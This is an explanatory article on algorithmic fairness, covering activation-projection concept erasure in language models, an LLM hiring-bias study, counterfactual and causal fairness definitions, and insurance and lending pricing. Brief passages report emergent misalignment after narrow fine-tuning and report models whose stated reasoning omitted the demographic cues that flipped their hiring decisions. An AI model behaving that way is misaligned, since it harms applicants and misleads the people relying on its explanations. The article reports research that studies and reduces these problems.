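A language model represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the network updates. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations for texts about men from the average for texts about women.

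Let v be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be a list of activations. The formula

h′ = h − (h · v)v

removes the part of h that lies along v. The dot product h · v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far h extends in that direction.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and v = (0.6, 0.8). One résumé gives h = (2, 1), and the same résumé with a different name gives h = (3.2, 2.6). Their dot products with v are 2 and 4. Subtracting 2v from the first and 4v from the second leaves (0.8, −0.6) in both cases, so the next layer gets the same input whichever name is on the résumé.

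Setting either number to zero wouldn't achieve this, because both carry information about the name, as with the rotated inputs in MountainCar. Projecting out a direction is like rotating the inputs back before applying a mask.

A gentler edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (h · v − b)v,

where b is the midpoint. In the example b is 3, and both résumés become (2.6, 1.8). This changes the original activations less, so it is less likely to disrupt the rest of the model.

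### A test on hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compares this gentler edit with instructions against bias. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest the applicant's race and gender, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four such instructions.

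The instructions worked in a simple setting, where interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name and location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

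Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but a gap returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the researchers changed the demographic signal.

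The internal edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial prompts, and applied the edit to every word at every layer. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group, such as Morehouse's or Georgetown's. The model therefore seems to represent race similarly whether it infers race from a name or a college.

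The intervention reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Projecting the directions to zero, as in the first formula, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is good evidence that adding the edit to an instruction helps more than the instruction alone. But the edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers tested it only on open models, and a company that rents a commercial model usually can't apply it. The researchers also measured average differences between groups, whereas Christian and Mazor measured how far each answer was from a blind one. The edit changed overall acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in unbiased settings, but individual decisions could have changed in both directions.

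The biases also change as companies release new models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points and one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points. It found no gap in 2026. Employers therefore need to repeat these tests whenever they change models.

### Removing a concept during training

Researchers can also use projection to change what a model learns. Fine-tuning on narrow data can teach a model more than its designers intended. For example, a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

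In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which aims to make a model fit its training data without relying on an unwanted concept. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method projects out the directions for that concept throughout fine-tuning, both when the model computes its output and when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the model.

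Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with several other methods, including their own, the inoculation adapter, on nine tasks. In one task, they trained a model on the extreme-sports advice translated into French, aiming for it to answer in French without becoming misaligned. On average, concept ablation had a worse trade-off than the inoculation adapter between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one.

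Instead of removing the concept, researchers can train the model with an inoculation adapter, an add-on that already produces the unwanted behaviour. Training then puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn that behaviour, and the researchers detach the add-on afterwards. The basic version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also lost some of the wanted ones. Results varied widely between tasks and the confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking is tentative.

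### What survives, and what is lost

Projecting out one direction often leaves part of a concept behind. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measured this for 472 concept-model pairs. On average, projection removed 66.3% of the separation the concept produced in the activations.

Later layers can also restore what an edit removed from an earlier one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projected out a direction linked to an unwanted behaviour at all 80 layers of a model. The behaviour fell from 21 to 9 of 50 cases in one test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. Finding a direction that works for every kind of prompt is also difficult. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, whose edit roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalised poorly to prompts with a different format.

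Some information doesn't lie along any single direction. Suppose one group's activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and the other's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so removing the difference between their averages changes nothing. A network can still identify the group by checking whether the two signs match.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) explains that the guarantees for existing linear methods cover only information that a linear classifier could recover. Existing nonlinear methods remove more in practice, but it is often unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover. The paper proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees that hold, under certain conditions, for the whole population of texts.

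A classifier's failure to find an attribute is weak evidence that a model can't use it. A more direct test is to change the attribute in the text and check whether the model's decision changes, though this covers only the clues to the attribute that the testers think of.

All of these methods can also remove useful information. In *RAT-Bench*, Microsoft's Azure tool reduced identification the most, but it often deleted harmless text. A model may infer from membership of a robotics club that an applicant is male, but the membership may also be evidence of technical skill.

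An internal edit can cause similar problems if engineers use it for the wrong task. Suppose a hospital removes the direction for sex from a model that screens job applicants, then uses the same model to interpret blood tests whose normal range differs between men and women. Because the edit applies only while the model runs, the hospital could switch it off for the blood tests. But a single task can need information that designers want to exclude. If a clinic needs a nurse who speaks Tamil, the model has to read the applicants' languages, which can also reveal their ethnicity.

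## Which inputs may a fair decision depend on?

A clinic that needs a Tamil-speaking nurse has a good reason to consider applicants' languages, but a bank deciding on a loan does not. Language correlates with a protected attribute in both cases, so correlation alone can't settle whether an input is fair. Researchers have proposed several competing rules for deciding this.

The simplest rule forbids the protected attribute and allows everything else. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call this fairness through unawareness and use a car insurance example to show how it can produce unfair results. Aggressive drivers in the example have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices using only the colour of the car will overcharge people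 of that race.

For example, let U be a driver's aggression, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let A be 1 for half the drivers, who belong to that race, and 0 for the rest. Suppose the preference for red is X = U + A and the expected cost of accidents is U. An insurer that sees both X and A can charge X − A, which equals U. Removing race from the inputs creates the unfairness here, because the best linear price without race is 0.8(X − 0.5), under which drivers with A = 1 pay 0.8 more than equally aggressive drivers with A = 0.

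### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues propose that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. If D is the decision, x the person's other observed characteristics and a their attribute, the condition is

P(D_a′ = d | x, a) = P(D_a = d | x, a)

for every decision d and every other value a′ of the attribute. D_a′ is the decision that the same person would have received with the value a′.

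Checking this condition means estimating the person's hidden background factors from what is known about them, changing the attribute, and then recalculating everything the attribute affects, including the decision. A driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 must have U = 0.5, so with A = 0 the same driver would have had X = 0.5. The price set without using race would fall from 0.8 to 0, while the price set using race would stay at 0.5.

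Kusner and colleagues prove that a policy is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. This condition isn't necessary, since the insurer's fair price combines two variables that fail it in a way that cancels the effect of race. The condition also has a loophole, because it allows a policy to use the race of a person's mother, which the person's own race doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues reply that designers should then add the mother's race to the protected attributes.

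"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the rule on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, using earlier grades and an entrance exam to predict first-year grades. The paper assumes that race and sex affect both inputs, so the strict rule, which excludes any input they affect, leaves no observed input to use.

Two models therefore use new inputs. One assumes that a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects all the scores, and uses an estimate of it for each student. The other predicts each score from race and sex and uses only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The table shows the typical size of the prediction error (root mean squared error).

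| Inputs | Error |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Earlier grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Differences from the scores predicted by race and sex | 0.918 |

The loss of accuracy is small. Kusner and colleagues also suspect that first-year grades are themselves biased, so part of the extra error may come from no longer reproducing that bias. But the school must know each applicant's race and sex to compute either new input. The US ban on considering a borrower's sex seems to rule out a similar correction for loans.

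### Predicting grades from a high school

In the admissions example from Everitt and colleagues, race affects university grades only through the high school a student attends and the quality of education there. Gender has no effect on the school or the grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school.

Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size. In group A, 80% of students attend a strong school, compared with 40% in group B. Students from strong schools have an average university grade of 3.5 and the others average 2.5, whatever their race. The best model predicts 3.5 or 2.5 depending on the school. Adding the applicant's race as an input doesn't change these predictions, because race adds no information once the school is known.

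The model is still counterfactually unfair. In group B, 60% of students attend a weak school, but only 20% would have attended one if they had belonged to group A. So at least 40% of group B would have received a higher prediction if their race had been different.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to it. Here race has a response incentive and gender doesn't. A badly trained model could still be unfair with respect to gender, because gender is one of its inputs, but the unfairness wouldn't improve its performance.

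Withholding the high school removes the incentive to respond to race. The model then predicts 3.1 for everyone, which is fair but doesn't help choose between applicants. Withholding the school also makes race useful for prediction, because a model that learned an applicant's race could predict 3.3 for group A and 2.9 for group B. A new input that correlates with race, such as a postcode, could therefore bring the unfairness back. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking early in the design whether a sensitive attribute would improve predictions in this way.

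### Allowing some effects and forbidding others

The university might argue that a better education is a legitimate reason to predict better grades, even if race affects who receives one. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) allow for such arguments in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* by calling a variable "resolving" if designers accept the protected attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a directed path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

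Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their rate was slightly higher than men's once department was adjusted for. If the choice of department is resolving, its effect on admissions is acceptable. Someone who thinks discrimination steers women towards certain departments could refuse to call that choice resolving, and would then see a problem in the same data.

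This approach treats every path from the attribute as suspect unless designers excuse it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe the opposite approach, which allows every path except those through a chosen proxy, such as a person's name. Setting the proxy to a different value must then leave the distribution of the decision unchanged.

Deleting the proxy from the inputs achieves this only if it doesn't affect the other inputs. Suppose employers have long turned away applicants with certain names, so that having such a name costs a person one year of work experience on average. A hiring score based on experience alone would pass on the penalty. A score that sees the name can add the year back. In the linear case, if the proxy P changes an input X by β per unit, the fair score is proportional to

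X − βP,

so the policy needs the forbidden variable in order to cancel its effect. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) makes a similar point about protected attributes. Without access to the attribute, a predictor can't in general remove its forbidden influences without removing the permitted ones too.

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, extend this idea from predictions to policies. They consider a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide which families to visit. Race should have no direct effect on the decision, but it may be acceptable for race to have an effect through features M that predict abuse. The direct effect is

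E[D(s, M(s′))] − E[D(s′)],

where D(s, M(s′)) is the decision about a family if its race were s but its features were those it would have had with race s′.

Their method searches for a "fair world", the distribution closest to the real data in which all the forbidden effects are zero, and learns the best policy for that world. But new calls come from the real world, so the policy can't use a family's actual race or features M. Instead, it averages over their possible values or replaces them with random draws from the fair world. The policy therefore loses the information M contains about the particular family, even though the path through M is permitted. Nabi and colleagues describe avoiding this loss in general as an open problem.

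In a simulation with two decisions per case, the fairness constraints lowered the average outcome from 7.22 to 6.10 with one learning method and from 7.62 to 6.27 with another. The fair policies still did better than the decisions in the simulated records, which averaged 4.82.

They also used data on 5,278 defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for their risk of reoffending. For most values of θ, the penalty for releasing someone who reoffends, the fair policy narrowed the racial gap in detention but didn't close it. Detaining anyone carried a penalty of 1, and releasing someone who didn't reoffend earned a reward of 1, so the best unrestricted policy detains people whose probability of reoffending is above 2/(1 + θ). Raising θ from 2 to 3 lowers that threshold from 67% to 50%. When θ was above 3, both the fair and the unrestricted policies detained more people than the scores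 had implied, so treating groups more equally didn't guarantee anyone more lenient treatment.

### Choosing inputs without a causal graph

All of these methods need a causal graph. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace it with statistical tests. Designers first name the protected attributes and the admissible variables, through which those attributes may affect the decision. For a loan, the admissible variables might be the type and length of loan that the applicant chose. Every other input must then pass one of two tests:

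- The input is independent of the protected attributes, given some subset of the admissible variables (which may be empty).
- The input is independent of the outcome, given the admissible variables and all the inputs that passed the first test.

An input that passes the first test adds no information about race beyond what the admissible variables reveal. An input that passes only the second test may reveal race, but it doesn't help predict the outcome, so the best possible predictor doesn't use it.

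Galhotra and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on the selected inputs satisfies

P(D = d | do(race = s), do(admissible = v)) is the same for every s.

This condition is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it compares whole distributions. Kusner and colleagues warn that a policy could meet conditions on average effects by discriminating strongly against half of a group and in favour of the other half.

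The proof also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it. Two inputs that are each independent of race but together predict it violate this assumption, and both would pass the tests.

The second test has another weakness, because real classifiers aren't the best possible predictors. Galhotra and colleagues found that several inputs that passed only this test did influence their classifier's predictions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover those inputs. The tests also reject some safe inputs that only an experiment could identify.

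Even so, the method did well on four real datasets, covering medical spending, credit, reoffending and income. Classifiers that used all inputs were the most accurate but the least fair, while using only admissible inputs made them fair but much less accurate. Classifiers that used the selected inputs kept most of the accuracy, and their predictions depended almost not at all on the protected attribute, given the admissible variables. Testing inputs in batches, and splitting a batch only when it failed, cut the number of tests on the credit data from 525 to 81.

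The tests don't check whether the variables listed as admissible should be on that list. In the reoffending data, the researchers treated age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge as admissible. They found that this information was correlated with race, so someone still has to decide whether that correlation is acceptable.

### Asking people which inputs are fair

One way to decide is to ask the public. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had 200 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform judge each input for two tasks. One was predicting reoffending from nine inputs in the COMPAS data. The other was predicting, from 30 inputs, whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. For each input, the workers answered three questions:

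- Is it fair to use this information?
- Is it fair if it makes the prediction more accurate?
- Is it fair if it makes false predictions of high risk more likely for one group than for another?

The researchers did not define "fair" because they wanted people's intuitive judgements. Workers rated the current charge and prior offences as fairest, juvenile records lower, and age, sex and race lowest. Support rose if an input improved accuracy and fell sharply if it increased disparity. Very conservative workers rated inputs as fairer than very liberal ones did, so the result depends on who is asked.

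Grgić-Hlača and colleagues judge a set of inputs by the share of people who accept every input in it. If 80% accept one input and 80% accept another, between 60% and 80% accept both, depending on how many people object to both. Adding an input does not lower this share if everyone who objects to it already objects to another input in the set. The researchers then look for the most accurate classifier whose set of inputs is accepted by at least a required share of people.

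The COMPAS data had few enough inputs to train a classifier on each of the 512 subsets. When everyone had to agree that an input was fair to use, no input qualified. Loosening the requirement first admitted the number of prior offences, which raised accuracy sharply, and then details of the charge, which added little. Once up to 55% of people could object, age replaced some of the earlier inputs and accuracy jumped again. Requiring high agreement always lowered accuracy somewhat.

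In both datasets, models using the sets with high agreement also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. The researchers attribute this to the accepted inputs having little correlation with race, and they don't expect the same result everywhere. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) objects that the researchers' definition covers the inputs but not the logic that connects them to a decision. People might accept age as an input, for example, but not a model that labels every 19-year-old high-risk.

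### When one decision leads to the next

Choosing fair inputs is harder when a policy makes repeated decisions about the same person. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study a programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week for 12 weeks, a policy chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor, using information such as the patient's reported pain. They cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a policy that uses reported pain could offer them fewer counsellor calls.

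Suppose one group reports one point less pain than equally ill patients in another group, and half of each week's score carries over to the next. The gap is 1 point in the first week, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, so adding back one point corrects only the first week's score. The policy's decisions also affect later scores. If a patient reports too little pain for the policy to assign a counsellor's call, this affects how they feel the following week. By the third week, the pain score also reflects decisions that depended on the patient's group.

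Zhang and colleagues therefore reconstruct each patient's history as it would have been with a different attribute. If a patient's score is at the 70th percentile for their own group, given their previous score and treatment, the method assigns the 70th percentile for the other group, given the reconstructed previous score. The policy receives the patient's actual score and the reconstructed scores for all other groups. If the estimates are perfect, this list is the same whichever group the patient belongs to, so any policy based on it is counterfactually fair.

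The test used records from 207 patients. The table shows the percentage of decisions that would have changed if the patient's attribute had been different.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Attribute removed | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Sees reconstructed scores for all groups | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Removing the attribute accounted for most of the improvement, and when the attribute was sex, removing it worked better than the new method. The comparison may also favour the new method, because the researchers used that method's own reconstructions to measure unfairness. The records provide little evidence of how much a policy loses by being fairer, since even random decisions earned about 57.0 and no policy averaged more than 57.5. In simulations, where the true effects were known, the new method was fairer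 than every alternative except random choice, but earned less than the policy that omitted the attribute.

The definition of fairness here compares each patient with a counterfactual version of themselves who received the same earlier treatments. This makes sense if a fair policy chose those treatments, because it would have made the same choices for both. But if an unfair policy chose them, the definition takes the harm from those treatments as given.

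### Objections to the causal rules

Matching percentiles assumes that a patient would have had the same rank in the other group, and no data can confirm this. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, discusses the general problem in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Suppose exam scores have the same distribution in two groups, and a student scores well above average. In one causal model, the student would have had the same score in the other group. In another, the hidden factors that determine scores in one group are unrelated to those in the other, so the student would probably have scored closer to the average. No data can distinguish the two models, because nobody can observe the same student in both groups. Yet a policy that uses the exam score is counterfactually fair under the first model but not the second.

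Kusner and colleagues accept that causal models are conjectures, which designers should revise as evidence comes in. They also mention a method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once. But a disputed causal model is a weak basis for telling a rejected applicant that the decision was fair.

Some critics doubt that it makes sense to speak of changing a person's race. Kilbertus and colleagues consider such interventions very hard to conceptualise, which is one reason they work with proxies such as names. Experimenters can change the name on a job application, even if they can't change the applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues treat "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible alone. They regard experiments with names as changing one aspect of race, how others perceive it. This defence is reasonable for a single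 hiring decision, but less convincing for a lifetime of schooling and housing, where the answer depends on which specific changes one includes.

A more practical objection to the strict rule, raised in *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023), is that removing everything the attribute affects loses important information and sometimes eliminates most or all of the inputs, as in the law school data. Designers can recover some of that information by estimating hidden factors, but this requires the assumptions that critics dispute.

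The worry Silva takes most seriously is that a fair decision may not help the person who receives it. If local customers are prejudiced against a business owner, the business is more likely to fail. A counterfactually fair score doesn't single out this disadvantage, so the owner may get a loan and end up in debt. Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and having governments or charities share the cost when such loans fail.

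## Does leaving out race or sex make decisions fairer?

The insurer in the red-car example overcharged people of one race because it priced by the colour of the car without knowing their race. Leaving out a protected attribute can also help the group that the rule should protect, at another group's expense.

Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups of customers, S = 0 and S = 1. A risk factor X is present (X = 1) in 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. A customer's expected cost is

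10X + 20S.

If the insurer uses both variables, it charges each person their expected cost, so the average price is 2 in the first group and 28 in the second.

Now suppose the law forbids the insurer to use S. Of the customers with X = 1, 80% belong to the second group, so their average cost is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26. Of the customers with X = 0, only 20% belong to the second group, so their average cost is 4. The insurer charges these averages, so the risk factor now raises a customer's price by 22, although it raises their cost by only 10.

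### How one input takes over the effect of another

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let β be the amount that X really adds to the cost and γ the amount that S adds. Let α be the share of customers with X = 1 who belong to the second group, minus the same share among customers with X = 0. If the insurer leaves out S, the weight on X becomes

β + αγ,

which is 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22 in the example. The extra 12 vanishes if either α or γ is zero. Leaving out S is therefore harmless if no permitted input correlates with it. It is also harmless if S adds no information about the cost once X is known, a case that *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) considers free of discrimination.

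Whether the new prices are fairer depends on the standard. Everyone in the second group pays less than when the insurer used S, and everyone in the first group pays more. The gap between the groups' average prices falls from 26 to 13.2. But a customer in the first group with the risk factor now pays 26 while costing the insurer only 10, because most people with the risk factor belong to the second group.

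Leaving out an attribute also achieves less as a model gains more inputs. Suppose the insurer adds a variable that has no effect on costs but matches S for 90% of customers in each group. The gap rises from 13.2 to about 20, because the variable is a good proxy for S.

### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove these proxy effects without discarding every input that correlates with the attribute. It has two steps:

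1. Estimate the cost from both X and S, so that X gets only its own weight of 10.
2. When setting prices, replace each customer's S with the population average, which is 0.5.

The price is then 10X + 20 × 0.5, which is 10 without the risk factor and 20 with it. The table compares the options. The error is the average squared difference between a customer's price and their expected cost.

| Method | Price if X = 0 | Price if X = 1 | Gap between group averages | Error |
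|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X and S | 0 or 20 | 10 or 30 | 26 | 0 |
| Leave out S | 4 | 26 | 13.2 | 64 |
| Average S out | 10 | 20 | 6 | 100 |
| Leave out X and S | 15 | 15 | 0 | 185 |

Averaging is less accurate than leaving S out, because it gives up the information about S that X carries. It is still much more accurate than leaving out both S and X.

Insurance researchers use a more general version, which *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) credits to Lindholm and colleagues. If μ(x, s) is the expected cost of a customer with X = x and S = s, the price is

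Σₛ μ(x, s) P*(s),

where P* is a fixed set of weights, usually each group's share of the population. An insurer that leaves out S charges nearly the same sum, but with weights P(s | x), which change with the customer's risk factor. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes μ and P* as the method's two ingredients. To estimate μ, the insurer needs past data that includes S, but it doesn't need to know S for a new customer.

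The averaged prices cover the insurer's costs in the example only because the effects of X and S add up. Suppose S raised costs only for customers with the risk factor, so that the expected cost was 10X + 20XS. The average cost would then be 13 per customer, but the averaged prices would bring in only 10, so the insurer would have to add a surcharge.

By design, averaging also keeps the part of the gap between groups that comes from X itself, which is 6 in the example. If X is a criminal record that partly reflects biased policing, the method leaves that bias in place.

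### Predicting missed court dates in New York

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) tested averaging on records of 264,379 Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial. It used inputs such as age, current charge and past convictions to predict who would fail to appear in court. Every input correlated with race, so a rule against using inputs that correlate with race would have excluded them all.

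They then compared the model's weights with and without race as an input. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants, so leaving out race shifted some of this effect onto other inputs. A drunk-driving charge, which was three times as common among white defendants, lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points when the model included race and by 7.2 points when it didn't. No other weight changed by more than 0.2 points. Proxy effects were much weaker in these data than in the insurance example.

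Yang and Dobbie's second method learns the weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone. This changed the weights much more. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.8, and a property charge raised it instead of lowering it. The method can be used without knowing a new defendant's race, but it ignores any evidence that an input predicts risk differently for Black defendants.

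According to Yang and Dobbie, both methods would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. Their data can't show how often the men judges had kept in jail would have missed court if released.

### Assigning treatments instead of prices

Athey and Wager describe another approach, which uses the protected attribute to estimate each treatment's effect but not to assign treatments. The resulting policy can still use proxies for the attribute.

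Suppose now that a training course costs 22 per person and its benefit is 10X + 20S. People with X = 1 gain 26 on average, so the best policy that uses only X offers the course to all of them. Because X predicts S, this policy reaches 80% of the second group and 20% of the first. If the designers averaged S out of the estimated benefits, people with X = 1 would appear to gain only 20, and nobody would get the course.

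*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* measured how much of the link between assignments and the protected attributes, here sex and nationality, remains in practice. Its data covered 64,262 unemployed people in Switzerland, whom a policy could assign to vocational, computer or language courses, an employment programme, job-search help or nothing. The policies in the table used age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree, and the first also used sex and nationality. A link of 0 means assignments are unrelated to the protected attributes, and 1 is the maximum.

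| Policy | Link to sex and nationality | Months employed, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sex and nationality | 0.459 | 17.91 |
| Leaves them out | 0.266 | 17.88 |
| Leaves them out and adjusts the other inputs | 0.089 | 17.88 |
| Gives everyone a computer course | 0 | 17.87 |
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 0.065 | 14.53 |

The adjustment replaces each input with the person's rank among people of the same sex and nationality, much like the percentile matching of pain scores in the opioid study. After the policy stopped using sex and nationality directly, its decisions were still linked to them, and the adjustment removed most of that link.

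To apply this policy to people's actual earnings, a job centre needs a different earnings threshold for each group. The readable version of the policy therefore starts with the person's sex and nationality, which the designers had left out of the inputs.

Fairness seems to have reduced expected employment very little here, but this test is weak evidence of how much it usually would. Giving everyone the same course did nearly as well as the best of these policies, so there was little benefit to lose. Compared with the policy that only left out sex and nationality, a version that also adjusted the estimated benefits lowered expected employment for about 5% of people and raised it for another 5%. Both groups were older and had earned less than average.

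Leaving out sex and nationality didn't always help. When the researchers counted only employment in the second year, or only in the final 12 months, the policy that left out these attributes made decisions more strongly linked to them than the policy that used them did.

### Equal treatment and equal results

Equal access to a programme doesn't guarantee equal benefits from it. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that groups admitted to job training at equal rates may still differ in their access to transport or childcare. In data from an entrepreneurship programme, they found that one group was nearly 20% less likely than another to get an internship.

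A policy that uses race or sex can sometimes do more for the worse-off group. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* proves this for the goal of maximising the worst-off group's average outcome. If the policy can use any input and there is no limit on the number of treatments, a policy that maximises the overall average also meets this goal, because it can choose the best treatment for each group without worsening outcomes for the other.

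Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, warn that fairness constraints can leave both groups worse off. For example, a health programme could make its benefits equal by treating nobody. They propose choosing the fairest policy among those where neither group could gain without the other losing. If the law forbids using race or sex as an input, they apply the same procedure to the policies that don't use it.

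### When hiding the attribute rewards irrelevant proxies

Some methods use race or sex during training to make selection rates similar across groups, but withhold that attribute when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that this rewards the model for guessing each person's group.

In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past success depended only on years of experience. Women averaged 5 years and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. A model trained to hire men and women at similar rates favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom an ordinary model would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

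A second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. To imitate past bias, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The other inputs revealed only a little about an applicant's sex, but the fairness method still rejected 43 students whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to reach given selection rates is to use race or sex openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. An employer would then hire the most promising women and the most promising men, regardless of hair length.

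The objection applies to methods that must produce similar selection rates without access to the attribute. It probably also applies to the method in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, which trains a network to summarize the other inputs without revealing the attribute. It doesn't apply to averaging, because if the insurer estimates costs with S included, an irrelevant variable that correlates with S gets a weight of zero and the gap stays at 6.

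Leaving out an attribute such as sex also leads a model to use irrelevant proxies, but because they improve its predictions, not because a rule pushes it towards equal rates. If sex helps to predict the outcome and hair length helps to predict sex, the model will use hair length in place of sex.

### Lending

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence of what happens when a lender leaves out race and sex. The study uses repayment records for 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform, along with all the inputs the lender used to estimate risk. Software made every decision without race or sex as an input.

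Their test compares profits, because loans to different groups should be about equally profitable if interest rates match risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore paid relatively low interest rates for their risk, and women paid relatively high ones.

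The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a similar model on the same inputs. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex removed both errors but barely changed the model's overall ability to rank borrowers by risk, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. A lender that checked only this score would have concluded that race and sex didn't matter.

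Including race and sex as inputs would change the decisions more. Approvals would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

Black borrowers here resemble the second group in the insurance example, whose members cost more than X alone suggests. Leaving out S lowered that group's average price from 28 to 21.6. Using race would make prices more accurate but widen the gap between groups, which fits the view that fairness means equally risky people pay the same. Averaging race out would narrow the gap further, which fits the view that fairness means race does not affect prices even through a proxy.

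Coots and colleagues looked for other explanations. The lender did aim for higher profits on riskier loans, but that should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable, not less. Differences in how people shopped for loans didn't explain the pattern either. The study's main weaknesses are that it covers one lender and that the platform had to estimate each borrower's race and sex, mostly from names.

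Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated different legal regimes with public data from an international non-mortgage lender. Forbidding sex as an input substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profits. In the machine-learning models, they traced the problem to how developers built and selected the other inputs when sex was missing, rather than to omitted-variable bias. Like the US audit, they found that leaving out sex can do harm, although the two studies measure discrimination differently.

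Gillis (2022) argues more broadly in *The Input Fallacy* that excluding protected characteristics is often ineffective and can even increase disparities. Gillis illustrates this with a hypothetical mortgage lender. The applications were real ones from the Boston area, but Gillis had to simulate who would default, using a model of which applications lenders had rejected. This is weaker evidence than repayment records because any discrimination in the past rejections could carry over into the simulated defaults.

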